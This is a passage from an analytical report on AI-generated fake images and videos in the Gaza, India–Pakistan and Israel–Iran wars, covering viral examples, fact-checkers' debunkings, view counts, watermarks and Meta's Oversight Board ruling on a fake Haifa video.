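The "All Eyes on Rafah" image had more than 44 million shares by the Wednesday, The Daily Dot reported, and Axios' *What's behind the "All Eyes on Rafah" image that went viral* (2024) put the count at more than 47 million after three days. A few days later, NPR reported nearly 50 million on Instagram alone. Some outlets counted shares as people. DW's *'All eyes on Rafah'* (2024), for example, wrote of 47 million accounts, which is right only if hardly anyone shared the image twice. These figures also count shares, while those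 for other war images count views. Each share took a deliberate tap and put the picture in front of the sharer's followers, so the views must have been far higher.

Almost no one can have taken the image for a photograph, since it showed snowy mountains, which Rafah doesn't have, and tents arranged to spell out an English sentence. But no one surveyed the people who shared it, and many may not have known that AI had made it. Quartz noted that Instagram had not labeled it as AI-generated, and The Daily Dot could not confirm that it was. If AbKa is right, viewers who saw Shah's account name on it would also have credited the wrong person. The image did not mislead people about its main point, that displaced people in Rafah were in mortal danger, but it misrepresented the look of the place, which had no such tidy rows of tents.

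### Attention or displacement?

Both Malaysians defended the image as a way to get people to look at the war. Shah said that real photographs tended to reach few people on Instagram, and that the platform had removed graphic war pictures he posted. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher on AI and public debate, told NPR that the simple slogan, the timing and the celebrities contributed far more to the image's spread than the use of AI. He said the lack of gore also helped, because it made the image less likely to be removed.

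Critics thought the picture crowded out real ones. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch asked why people had shared a fake image more than 40 million times when real ones existed, according to PetaPixel's *New ‘All Eyes on Rafah’ Image Goes Viral* (2024). The satirist Saint Hoax, quoted in The National (2024), acknowledged that the picture raised awareness but compared it to the black squares people posted against racism in 2020, which critics thought had done little for the cause.

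404 Media's *All Eyes on Rafah's Virality Creates Market for AI Spam About Palestine* has the most concrete evidence that AI images displaced real photographs. Hundreds of imitations followed the original image, many from accounts that only wanted to go viral, and soon most results for the slogan on Facebook and Instagram were AI-generated. Meanwhile, the platforms' filters regularly hid real pictures of the dead. The filters caused some of the displacement, and they were in place before the image appeared. Showing that the image itself displaced photographs would require evidence that the people who shared it would otherwise have shared a real one. Many would probably have shared nothing, because sharing the image took only a tap.

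The AI image also drew attention to at least one real photograph. Within days, Instagram users were sharing an aerial picture of a crowd around shrouded bodies on stretchers, with text urging everyone who had shared the AI image to share this real one. Supporters of Israel responded with their own picture to share about the 7 October attack, and Israeli news outlets reported that Instagram had suspended at least one person who posted it, according to The Daily Dot.

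Nobody has measured whether the campaign changed anyone's opinion or any government's policy. Israel's bombing had razed Rafah by December 2024, so the attention was not enough to save the city, but it may have had smaller effects.

### Floods, real and generated

Winter storms flood Gaza's tent camps, and people now post AI images of the flooding. When Storm Byron arrived in December 2025, a TikTok account posted a clip of children standing in floodwater and labelled it as containing AI content. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, found that somebody had posted the clip on X the same day, with a caption that called for justice for Palestine and did not mention AI. One child in the clip seemed to be missing the lower part of his body. The same TikTok account posted several other AI clips of the flooding as if they were authentic. The danger was real, and the UN's migration agency was warning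 that hundreds of thousands of displaced people could face flooding.

Heavy rain returned in early November 2026, flooding thousands of tents, and a collapsing sand dune killed three children and their pregnant mother. A night-time picture of flooded tents, made with OpenAI's tools, then circulated as evidence of the rains. Zazoom's *Questa foto notturna delle tende allagate a Gaza è stata generata* (2026) reports this from a fact-check by the Italian news site Open.

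People who wanted to deny the suffering also used AI. On 14 November an Israel-based Facebook account posted a picture, labelled as AI content, of film crews gathered round children in an artificial pool of muddy water. Two days later another Facebook user posted it as a reason to distrust the mainstream media and added: "It's been verified as genuine and not AI." Driver's *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship* describes how Australia's AAP news agency exposed the fake. The cameraman's screen shows a different scene from the one in front of him, and Google's detector found an invisible watermark indicating that the picture was made or edited with OpenAI's software.

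In this case the watermark survived after reposts dropped the visible label. Reposts had also dropped the labels on GDH's drawing, AbKa's tents and the TikTok clip. All four original posters had said openly that their pictures came from AI. But the watermark helps only people who think to check it, and someone who reads that a picture is already "verified" has less reason to check.

The claim that Palestinians stage their suffering, which its promoters call "Pallywood", is much older than these pictures. It was among the five most widespread false stories that EDMO recorded in October 2023, when the images used to support it were mostly recycled. BOOM traced one clip of supposed fake injuries to a 2017 television report about Palestinian film-making, and a picture of a "corpse" using a phone to a Halloween party in Thailand. An image generator can make a picture of a scene that no existing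 image shows, such as a film crew at a particular flood in a particular week.

Some of these AI pictures circulated again after being debunked. Zazoom's *Gaza tornano come vere le immagini IA per negare le alluvioni* (2026) describes a Facebook graphic about a video of children in muddy water under a tent. The graphic claimed that the video was not AI but real footage of a staged scene, and that a wider shot revealed an inflatable pool and a man with a garden hose. L'Italiano's *Gaza, tornano come «vere» le immagini IA per negare le alluvioni* (2026) reports that fact-checkers had already debunked the images in 2025 and that the graphic's source was a supposed dissident with no surname.

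Anti-Israeli fakes circulated in the same weeks. On 19 November a Facebook user posted a picture of two Israeli soldiers pouring water over a crying girl in the rubble, with a comment about the shame of Zionism. Facta's *Questa immagine di militari israeliani che gettano acqua contro una bambina* (2026) traced it to an AI video where the Palestinian flags have a Star of David in the middle. The picture showed an invented act of cruelty by soldiers, which is a more serious falsehood than a generated picture of a flood that did happen.

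Sympathetic fakes can also help people who deny the suffering. On 12 November the German site Journalistenwatch called a flood video AI-generated and presented it as proof of a Palestinian "fake machine". Ulrike Eifler, a politician of the Left party, had shared the video on X and reportedly deleted it. Faktenfackel's *Journalistenwatch* (2026) rated the site's article misleading because it relied on one video and three reactions on X, while the flooding itself was well documented.

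## Two short wars in 2025: India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and Israel and Iran for twelve days in June. Generators had improved a good deal since the first weeks of the war in Gaza, and some AI fakes now drew more views than any recycled clip. Poor tools were therefore probably at least part of the reason AI fakes had been scarce in those weeks. In the war between India and Pakistan, however, old footage was still more common than AI fakes.

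### India and Pakistan: what the counts cover

On 22 April 2025 gunmen attacked tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and killed 26 people. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India launched missiles at nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Pakistan struck back, and the two sides announced a ceasefire on 10 May.

Within weeks, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in Washington, published *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025), which examined 437 misleading posts on X. Verified accounts had posted 179 of them (41%), and 73 of the 437 (17%) carried a Community Note.

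The researchers started from stories that fact-checkers such as BOOM, Alt News and AFP had already exposed. They searched in English, Hindi and Urdu for hashtags and keywords linked to those stories, such as #KarachiPort and "Nuclear Radiation", and collected 1,200 posts from several platforms, including the 437 from X. The sample therefore leans towards stories that a fact-checker had noticed.

The 17% is more informative, because fact-checkers had already dealt with most of these stories and five posts in six still had no correction under them. A note needs support from raters who usually disagree, and Indian and Pakistani users presumably agreed on little that week. X also had no AI note writers yet.

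Khan and colleagues did not report how many of the 437 posts contained AI-generated images. They sorted their material into types, including recycled footage, video game clips and AI content, but gave no total for any type. The paper describes nine AI fakes, six from the Indian side and three from the Pakistani side. It says recycled pictures were the most common technique in both countries, so AI images were probably a minority.

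### The ruined stadium

The most viewed of the nine was a still image of the cricket stadium in Rawalpindi, a Pakistani city next to the capital, in ruins after an Indian strike that never happened. One X user's post of it got 9.6 million views, 129,000 likes and 12,700 reposts. The post had no Community Note when the Center published its report. Another account's post of a different AI image of the stadium, supposedly after a drone strike, got a million views and had no note either.

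The most successful post of recycled footage got less than a third as many views as the stadium post. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), a study of false claims on X between 6 and 11 May, gives 2.9 million views for a clip of a plane crash in Philadelphia that a user passed off as an attack on the port of Karachi. But old clips circulated in many copies, and nobody has added up their views, so this compares only single posts.

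Mike Caulfield argued about Gaza that old footage makes AI unnecessary, and the limits of that argument may explain why someone generated this picture. Anyone who wants to show an explosion at night can reuse an image from another war. AI was useful here because the lie was about a specific place that people in the region knew. There was no old photograph of the Rawalpindi stadium in ruins, and they would have recognised a different stadium.

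Nobody surveyed the people who saw the picture. The post drew about one like for every 74 views, and a like may mean belief, patriotic approval or amusement. Pakistanis could check the claim easily because many people in Rawalpindi have phones, while Indian viewers mostly had to rely on what they saw online.

### The general who admitted losing two jets

On 8 May a video appeared in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, seemed to admit that India had shot down two Pakistani JF-17 fighter jets. Somebody had altered the sound and picture of real footage of him from 2024.

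This deepfake was much better than the Zelensky video of 2022. Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani online rights group, said in *Misinformation war rages online amid India-Pakistan tensions* (Hogan, 2025) that the lip movements were nearly perfect. The Urdu gave it away, because it was in the wrong dialect and included some words that Indians typically mispronounce. Pakistani listeners were therefore best placed to catch it, and many Indian viewers would have heard nothing odd.

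The spokesman's supposed admission that two jets had been lost was also believable. Both governments were disputing how many aircraft they had lost, and India did not confirm any losses of its own until June.

ISD found that the two most viewed copies of the clip on X had 824,800 and 365,000 views by 14 May. Both came from verified accounts and neither had a note. ISD called the clip perhaps the most impactful AI content of the conflict, although its most viewed copy had less than a tenth of the stadium picture's views. The clip stood out mainly because it got into the news. The Indian channel Sudarshan News and the journalist Harsh Vardhan Tripathi shared it, and Hogan reports that it reached mainstream news debates before anyone debunked it.

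Dad thinks the video achieved its aim of lowering Pakistani morale and inflating Indian victories. The evidence supports only part of that. Thousands of Indian accounts shared the clip, so it did help to spread a story of Indian success among Indians. But nobody has measured Pakistani morale, and Pakistanis could hear the accent.

In a deepfake from 1 May, Donald Trump threatened to "erase Pakistan" if it attacked India. One copy got 793,300 views, about as many as the most popular copy of the fake video of General Chaudhry. But the Trump copy had a Community Note within a day, and X put a "manipulated media" tag on every identical clip. ISD suggests that Chaudhry's lower profile made it harder for users and detection tools to be sure that the video of him was fake. Fame made a similar difference in Ukraine to fakes of Zelensky and of the little-known exile Aleksei Gubanov.

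### Newsrooms mostly went wrong without AI

Unlike the general's clip, most of the false reports on Indian television used old footage or none. At least ten Indian news channels reported an attack on Karachi port based on social media claims, according to ISD. Several outlets illustrated it with a picture of a 2023 naval drill. Others presented Israeli air strikes on Gaza as Indian strikes on Pakistan, or announced that Pakistan's army chief had been arrested after a coup. On 9 May the port's own X account reported heavy damage, but the port blamed hackers for the post.

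Hogan reports that these stories at first made residents of Karachi and Peshawar fear imminent attacks. When no attacks came, some filmed themselves drinking tea outdoors and set the clips beside the headlines. This is the clearest sign in either war that false reports changed what people expected to happen, and image generators had little to do with it.

Pakistani officials also shared fakes. A government account posted a montage with a clip from the video game Arma 3, which got 2.4 million views and had no Community Note for more than 20 hours. The deputy prime minister shared a page supposedly from the British newspaper The Daily Telegraph that called Pakistan's air force the "king of the skies". The newspaper had not printed it, and the Center's researchers classed the page as AI-generated.

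Notes could also disappear. A Pakistani journalist presented a picture of an Indian jet that had crashed in 2024 as a new loss. The picture had a note within ten minutes, but by 27 May the note had been removed without explanation. Some users asked Grok, X's chatbot, instead, but it could not keep up.

### What the Digital Rights Foundation added

The Digital Rights Foundation published a longer study in 2026. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, by Khan, Khan and colleagues, collected about 1,100 posts from X (275 posts), Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Bluesky between May and December 2025, so the set includes stories that continued to circulate after the fighting ended.

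The 1,100 posts include hate speech as well as false claims, so the total isn't a count of fakes. The researchers say they did not try to measure how common disinformation was or how it affected public opinion. The study also doesn't independently confirm the Center's findings, because the Center supplied the study's data from India.

It does describe the content more fully, especially the AI images of women. A rumour spread in Pakistan that its forces had captured an Indian woman pilot, which officials of both countries denied. Pakistani users then generated pictures and videos of Indian servicewomen in captivity, weeping, comforted by Pakistani airmen, or offered as the spoils of war. Many were openly sexual. Some named a real officer, Squadron Leader Shivangi Singh, and the Center calls the fakes about her the most sustained AI campaign from the Pakistani side.

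Some of these videos probably fooled almost no one, but a sexualised fake humiliates the woman in it whether or not viewers think it is real. Counts of how many people believed an image therefore leave out one of the worst harms from AI images in this war. Indian users also made AI clips for ridicule, such as videos of Pakistani politicians begging for water after India suspended a river treaty.

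A table in the study lists 17 YouTube channels that had posted false, hateful or sexualised material about the conflict, whether or not AI was involved. Their videos had about 48.9 million views between them, but 48.5 million of those were on one business coach's channel. The other sixteen, which include major news channels, had about 350,000 together.

When the foundation published the study, every X post it had documented from April and May 2025 was still online. Meta had removed much of the harmful material on Facebook and Instagram, but posts by established Indian news channels stayed up on Facebook and YouTube. The researchers write in one place that most of the TikTok videos were gone and in another that most of the misogynistic ones remained, which is hard to reconcile.

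### Israel and Iran: the missing ruins of Tel Aviv

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israeli cities, and Israel's defences intercepted many of them. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June.

Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation that works from Canada, expected to see old pictures passed off as new on the first day of the war, but found none from Tehran. Residents were posting so much real footage that nobody needed a substitute, and the main false claim was that some of this footage was fake. Factnameh's *The First AI War* reports that AI pictures of a flattened Tel Aviv, downed Israeli jets and huge craters began to appear in Persian, Arabic and Urdu after Iran fired its first missiles.

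This fits the pattern of the Rawalpindi stadium. There was real damage to film in Tehran. Tel Aviv was damaged too, but far less than Iran's supporters wanted to see, so there was no real footage of destruction on that scale.

In other cases, old material continued to circulate. Jewish News' *Phone-y war* reported that the British fact-checkers at Full Fact had examined at least a dozen viral cases within days, including both AI images and miscaptioned ones. EBU Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, a digest from the European Broadcasting Union, describes an image on X with a caption saying that Iran had launched missiles at Israel. It was posted before anyone had confirmed a launch and reached 4.5 million views. The digest also describes an AI clip of supposed damage in Iran, with hundreds of thousands of views on TikTok, in which firefighters stand motionless and then vanish.

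The largest figure comes from the BBC, which found that three AI-generated videos of the war had together passed 100 million views. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) cites this figure as a sign of how far such content had spread. The average is more than 33 million views per video, over three times the stadium picture's total. One person can account for several views, and the three videos were among the most successful fakes, so the figure indicates how far an AI video could spread in June 2025 but not how far a typical one did.

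### Fakes in the state's own outlets

The Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper tied to the Iranian state, posted one of the first viral examples on X, an aerial view of a ruined city under the words "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". Factnameh traced it to an Arabic TikTok account that regularly makes AI videos of imaginary destruction. The post stayed up after Factnameh debunked it and a Community Note appeared. The news outlets Fars, Nour News and Shargh then published a "before and after" film of Tel Aviv made almost entirely of AI-generated footage. Press TV, the state's English-language broadcaster, published a fake missile strike with a cartoonish explosion and quickly deleted it.

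The claim that lasted longest was that Iran had shot down Israeli F-35s, the most advanced fighters in Israel's air force. State television showed a picture of the supposed wreckage, in which the Star of David was in the wrong place and the grass around the crash was undamaged. Factnameh's detection tool rated the picture 98% likely to be AI-generated. Officials and state media repeated the claim for weeks. On 10 July state television withdrew it and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation".

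It is hard to say how much the picture contributed. Iranians who trusted the government had heard the claim from officials, and those who distrusted it had reason to doubt the photograph too. The picture did give television broadcasters something to show.

In most of these cases a state outlet reused a stranger's video. AFP's *Tech-fueled misinformation distorts Iran-Israel fighting* (2025) also traced widely shared clips of the war to a TikTok account that produces AI content. An editor who wanted video of a ruined Tel Aviv could find it in a social media feed, much as an editor in an earlier war could find video of an old explosion. An AI fake can therefore become recycled footage within days of being made.

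Fakes also circulated in Israel's favour, including a video of Iranians cheering "We Love Israel!". A counterpart video showed Israelis protesting for peace, with signs in meaningless letters that looked like Hebrew. Factnameh thinks Google's video generator Veo probably produced the second video.

### The gates of Evin prison

On 23 June Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many dissidents. The Israeli military confirmed the strike and called the prison a "symbol of oppression for the Iranian people". Iranian authorities said that 80 people died.

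Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, posted a short clip that day of the prison's entrance gates blowing apart. Forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated, according to the Oversight Board. There is no public evidence that Saar knowingly posted a fake. Alimardani and Gregory's *Iran-Israel AI war propaganda is a warning to the world* describes real footage that reached the human rights group WITNESS the same day. It was filmed from a nearby apartment and shows clouds of smoke over the prison.

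The clip is a hard case because the attack did take place, but the clip misrepresented what kind of attack it was. It shows a neat blast opening the gates, which suggests a strike meant to free prisoners, and leaves out the reported deaths and the damage inside the prison. Many Iranians who hated the prison wanted to see those gates fall, as Alimardani and Gregory point out, and that made the video persuasive.

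A fake may have reached Saar through a covert campaign. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025), by Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, exposed a network of more than 50 fake X profiles that urged Iranians to revolt. Citizen Lab thinks an Israeli government body, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the accounts began posting about explosions around the prison at 11:52 a.m., before the first media reports, and soon afterwards spread a fake AI-generated video. The timing suggests that whoever ran the accounts knew about the strike in advance, but it does not show how the video reached Saar. CyberScoop reported that the network had also shared a video, probably altered with AI, of a queue at a cash machine turning into a riot.

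### One fake from start to finish

The best documented fake of the June war was a minor one. Its history is public because a Facebook user took a complaint about it to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not.

On 15 June, two days into the war, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted a 23-second video of smoking, shattered buildings with the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". Iranian missiles were falling on Haifa, a port city in northern Israel, around that time. The page presented itself as a news source, but the person who posted the video was in the Philippines. The caption combined headlines about missiles, world leaders and wildfires with unrelated hashtags, apparently to appear in as many searches as possible.

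The post got more than 700,000 views. Several commenters pointed out that the video was AI-generated, and unrealistic white birds flew through it. AFP had already debunked a nearly identical clip, which seems to have started on TikTok.

Six users reported the post a total of nine times, but Meta's software did not rank any of the reports high enough for a human to review. Another program flagged the video as possible misinformation on the day it was posted and queued it for outside fact-checkers, who never reached it. Meta told the Board that this was normal because it flags more content than the fact-checkers can review.

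Other safeguards failed for different reasons. Meta automatically applies its ordinary "AI Info" label only to still images that carry metadata from a generator. For video, it relies on uploaders to disclose AI use, which someone posing as a news channel will not do. When fact-checkers rate a post false, Meta extends the rating to identical and near-identical copies, but its matching is narrow, and the Board suspects that the added text stopped AFP's rating from carrying over. Meta had also activated its crisis protocol for the war, but this did not change its automated systems.

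One of the users who had reported the video appealed to the Board, complaining that Meta allowed "terrorism acts" on its platform. The complaint does not clearly indicate that this person knew the video was fake. This is only one person, but someone who studies a post closely enough to appeal against it may still believe it is real.

The Board announced on 18 November 2025 that it would hear the case. Meta said on its case page, *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), that it removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, and that this video did not qualify. It also told the Board that too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

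Then the Board asked who ran the page. Meta investigated and found that the page's administrators had broken rules against fake identities and artificial engagement. It disabled three accounts, which also removed the page and the video. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, one of Meta's payment programmes.

### What the Board ordered, and what Meta did

The Board published its ruling on 10 March 2026, almost nine months after the post. It held that Meta should have applied its "High Risk AI" label, which is for realistic AI content that could seriously mislead the public on an important matter. Only Meta's in-house policy staff can apply that label.

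The order had little practical effect because the video was already gone. Other versions and screenshots were still circulating on Meta's platforms weeks after the original post, and the Board found that Meta had labelled none of them.

The Board refused to say that Meta should have removed the video, and considered a label the less intrusive remedy. It reasoned that an exaggerated picture of the damage would distress people but was unlikely to set off violence by Israeli civilians or influence the government's response. It also repeated a principle from an earlier case, that preventing people from being misled is not by itself a legitimate reason to restrict expression.

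The label does not reduce a post's reach, though users who try to share it may see a warning. Some Board members argued that in wartime Meta should also show such posts to fewer people or stop recommending them. The Board as a whole did not order this, although it acknowledged that a "false" rating from fact-checkers would have had the same effect.

The decision is reasonable for that video, but its reasoning depends on the video being fairly harmless. A fake evacuation order, or a fake atrocity in a town where two communities were already fighting, could meet the test for removal.

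The Board also made seven recommendations. Mansour (2026), in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, describes Meta's reply of 8 May from his position as the Board's co-chair:

- Meta declined to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content.
- It said that its existing work already covered a recommendation not to wait for outside partners before acting on dangerous falsehoods in a crisis.
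- It described three recommendations, on content credentials, detection tools and watermarks, as partly implemented.
- It was assessing whether it could apply the high-risk labels more often and publish the penalties for hiding AI use.

Mansour was disappointed, and noted that a few earlier recommendations had been under assessment for more than two years. He has an interest in the Board's advice being taken, but the Haifa case supports him on labels. If only in-house staff can apply a label, and only after someone alerts them to a post, the label will miss nearly everything in a twelve-day war.

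Meta eventually removed the Haifa video under a rule about fake accounts, which would have applied equally if the page had posted old footage from Syria. Meta could have enforced that rule in June without deciding whether the video was AI-generated.

### Who made the fakes, and why

In the war between India and Pakistan, the people who spread fakes were often openly patriotic. Some Indian influencers described their work as a form of "electronic warfare". Jaipur Dialogues, an account with more than 460,000 followers, told them to amplify anything that damaged Pakistan, "true or false". When a researcher from the Digital Rights Foundation warned users that one video was false, someone replied, "If it psychologically hurts the other side, it doesn't matter if it's fake." Corrections do little to stop people with that attitude, who may already know that what they are sharing is fake.

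Governments and news organisations on both sides mostly joined in after partisans started a story. Pakistan did lift a long ban on X during the fighting, which media in both countries described as a move to counter India's version of events. But neither the Center nor ISD identified who generated the stadium picture or the general's confession. The accounts that posted the popular copies are known, though their owners may have found the images elsewhere.

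The fakes about Iran and Israel had a wider range of sources. Some of the most successful began with TikTok accounts that generate scenes of destruction to attract viewers, apparently without serving either government. Iranian state outlets then used them for political purposes. If Citizen Lab is right, the Israeli government or a contractor secretly ran a network of accounts posing as Iranians, which required planning and money that few patriotic X users could provide.

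Profit best explains the Haifa page, which used random hashtags and was eligible for payments from Meta, though nobody has published what it earned. Money may also have motivated posts in South Asia, since X pays some creators, and ISD recommended cutting off the income of accounts known for false content. But no one has traced payments to particular posts there, and what the influencers wrote suggests that many would have posted for free.

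These motives affect whether a generator could have refused the requests. The picture of the stadium in ruins showed a real place in an ongoing war, so a rule against depicting real, ongoing events would have covered it if the provider could recognise the place. Such a rule would be harder to apply to an AI-generated image of a crater that users shared as proof of an Iranian strike on Israel. The image showed no identifiable city, and Factnameh found that it came from an art account that had posted it before the war began.

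## The Iran war of 2026: AI fakes in large numbers

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, several Gulf states and American bases in the region. A ceasefire began on 8 April and broke down on 8 July. A 60-day memorandum between Washington and Tehran expired on 17 August with no permanent deal, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026). There was still no settlement by early December.

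AI fakes appeared on the first day of the war. By 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought the war might already have set the record for viral AI images and videos in a conflict (EBU's *AI on the frontlines*). His impression carries some weight because he compiles daily lists of war fakes. Several organisations also tried to measure the problem, but they counted quite different things.

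### Counting the fakes

The cleanest count is in the New York Times article *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, in which Thompson and Cardia (2026) identified more than 110 distinct AI images and videos about the war from its first two weeks, or about eight a day. They counted each fake once, however many accounts posted it, so the figure is a minimum for how many fakes people made and doesn't measure how often people saw them.

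About a week into the war, BBC Verify put the combined views of the AI videos and fabricated satellite pictures it had analysed at hundreds of millions, without giving a number of fakes or an exact sum. A few days later, Dale reported tens of millions of views for fakes that experts such as Sardarizadeh had identified. Both figures could be right, because the total depends on which clips and copies are counted. The BBC had found that three AI videos together passed 100 million views in June 2025, so hundreds of millions for a longer list does not show that each fake reached more people than before. The number of different fakes is better evidence of growth, though nobody made a comparable count in 2025.

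The highest figure for AI's share comes from the Indian news site The Quint. Its article *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare* reports that nearly half of the claims its fact-checkers had examined by the 26th day of the war came with AI visuals, but it does not give the number of claims. The fact-checkers also noticed fewer old clips than in the wars in Ukraine or Gaza.

Others still saw plenty of old footage. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* reported that Full Fact had found at least 20 widely shared misleading pictures and videos, and that much of the misinformation was older material. Chopra (2026) described pro-Iranian accounts posting old videos to exaggerate the damage from Iran's missiles. At the end of March, Factnameh's *Iran's Information War* (2026) still listed recycled media as a primary trend in the Iranian state's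 output.

In March, 34 European fact-checking organisations published 1,690 articles, of which 665 (39%) were about this war, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026). The share for Gaza in October 2023 was 36%. The 665 articles cover false claims of every kind, including old videos and rumours without pictures, and several organisations may have written about the same fake. EDMO counted 338 articles about AI content that month, but on all subjects, including Hungary's election. Even if all 338 had been about the war, they would be only 51% of the war articles, so the share of AI content in Europe was probably well below The Quint's figure.

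Brookings (2026) found more than 5,000 Community Notes mentioning AI-related terms after the war began, the most since AI generators became widely available. This is a count of disputes about AI, not of fakes.

### Cyabra's 145 million views

Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* (2026) attributes more than 145 million views, 72% of them on TikTok, to a coordinated pro-Iranian campaign on X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Cyabra sells fake-account detection, so it has an interest in finding large campaigns.

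The total covers only posts that Cyabra attributed to this campaign, so it is not an estimate of views for AI war images in general. It may also include posts without AI images, because Cyabra describes reused captions and hashtags as well as deepfakes and gives no separate figure for the AI videos.

Cyabra's figures do not fit together well. It says the campaign got 145 million views in under two weeks. One of its investigations, covering 28 February to 7 March, found 37,000 posts by fake accounts with 18 million "potential views". Another, running to 23 March, found more than 40 million views for 47 accounts. Together these make 58 million over more than three weeks. "Potential views" may be an estimate of reach rather than a platform's count, which could account for part of the gap, but Cyabra does not reconcile the figures. The 145 million is best treated as a sign that pro-Iranian fakes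 did well on TikTok.

### Missiles over Tel Aviv

As its typical example, BBC Verify chose a clip of missiles striking Tel Aviv, with explosions in the background. The BBC found the clip in more than 300 posts, which users had shared tens of thousands of times.

*AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* (Atkinson, 2026) used a reverse image search to trace the clip to an Instagram post, the earliest known. Its caption included the prompt, the written instruction given to the generator, which asked for airstrikes on high-rise buildings. The caption ended with a disclaimer that the video was made with AI "for entertainment purposes only". The clip then appeared on Facebook with a caption claiming that somebody had "verified" it as genuine, the same claim that accompanied the fake film crew in Gaza.

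Telegram channels linked to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that protects Iran's regime, posted what seems to be the same clip under the title "Apocalyptic footage of Iran's missile barrage". Factnameh's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* points out that the rooftop pattern repeated across the neighbourhood. Atkinson pointed to a misshapen Israeli flag and warped solar panels. On X, some users asked Grok whether the video was real, and in many cases it replied that the video was real.

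Atkinson published on 6 March, so if someone made the clip during the war, it was exposed within six days. Nobody has published the date of the Instagram post, so a more exact figure isn't possible.

On 4 March, an X user posted a video of Iran supposedly destroying an American fleet in Bahrain and claimed that fleeing US soldiers had filmed it. Malashenko (2026), in *FAKE Video Purported To Show Real-Life 'Moment Iran Destroyed U.S. Navy Fleet'*, found that the video came from an account that had disclosed its use of AI.

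### The burning tower in Bahrain

Another early video shows a crowd looking up at fire, smoke and falling debris from the top of a high-rise building, supposedly in Bahrain after an Iranian strike. The Associated Press reported in *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (The Journal, 2026) that accounts associated with the Iranian government had shared the video to amplify Iran's successes, but did not name the accounts or identify the video's maker.

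People with no apparent connection to Iran shared the video too. Mahesh Jethmalani, a senior advocate at India's Supreme Court, posted it on X, where his post got nearly 80,000 views, according to The Quint's *AI-Generated Video Falsely Shared as One of Iranian Strike in Bahrain*.

*Iran strikes high-rise building in Bahrain, fire erupts?* (Sharon, 2026) is the earliest known debunking, from the evening of 2 March, Indian time, about two days after Iran began to retaliate. The fake video had mistakes that anyone could see by looking closely. Two cars were stuck together, a man's elbow passed through a backpack, and BOOM noticed pedestrians who suddenly appeared and disappeared. The Quint also found the original video of the strike, filmed at night.

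Iranian missiles did hit buildings in Bahrain, so the fake exaggerated a real danger. An AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames got tens of millions of views, though there was no credible evidence of damage to the tower. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, found an account presenting a 2015 photograph of the Burj Khalifa in fog as a picture of the tower on fire.

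### A radar in the wrong country

On 28 February the Tehran Times, the state-linked newspaper that had posted "Doomsday in Tel Aviv" in 2025, posted two satellite pictures on X. It said they showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it.

Fact-checkers exposed this fake faster than either of the videos. The same pair of pictures was also on Facebook that day with no description, and Schenk (2026) took a screenshot at 21:49 UTC for *Inconsistencies In Before/After Image Showing Damage To US Base In Bahrain*. He laid one picture over the other. The "after" picture had two extra structures on a nearly flat roof, and the solar panels had changed shape, which explosions do not cause. Years of building work were an unlikely explanation, because the same vehicles stood in exactly the same places in both pictures. He also identified the site as a US naval base in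 Bahrain, not Qatar.

Over the next month, others worked out how the image was made. On 3 March Summers reported that Google's detector had found SynthID in it, the invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to images. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth capture from 10 February 2025. Someone had used a Google tool to add the damage to that capture.

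The picture was debunked quickly but kept spreading. By 29 March the Tehran Times post had more than 950,000 views, and AFP put the picture's total across several languages in the millions.

Oddly, much of the story was true. Iran had hit the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite pictures show damage there, including to the white dome shown in the fake, though the details differ. Two missiles had struck Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar. Satellite images later showed that Iran had also damaged an early-warning radar in northern Qatar, the AN/FPS-132, so the newspaper could have waited for a real picture.

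Supporters of Iran circulated a separate AI picture of that second radar. Lead Stories (2026) compared the picture with Google Maps and with an artist's drawing made before the radar was built. Factnameh noted that the antenna in the picture was a solid octagon lying on the ground, while the real one has circular panels and stands on a large building.

Satellite pictures are well suited to fakery because few people know what a real one should look like. The AI researcher Symeon Papadopoulos told DW that if someone changes a small detail, "most likely nobody will notice". Commercial suppliers also restricted real images during the war. Planet Labs extended its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, and Vantor blocked pictures of US and allied bases, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*.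 Both companies said they were not acting on government orders. The delay made later fakes harder to disprove, though it cannot explain a fake from the first day of the war. One X account posed as MizarVision, a Chinese satellite analysis company, and shared a picture of a Qatari refinery with smoke plumes that were copies of each other.

### Who made them

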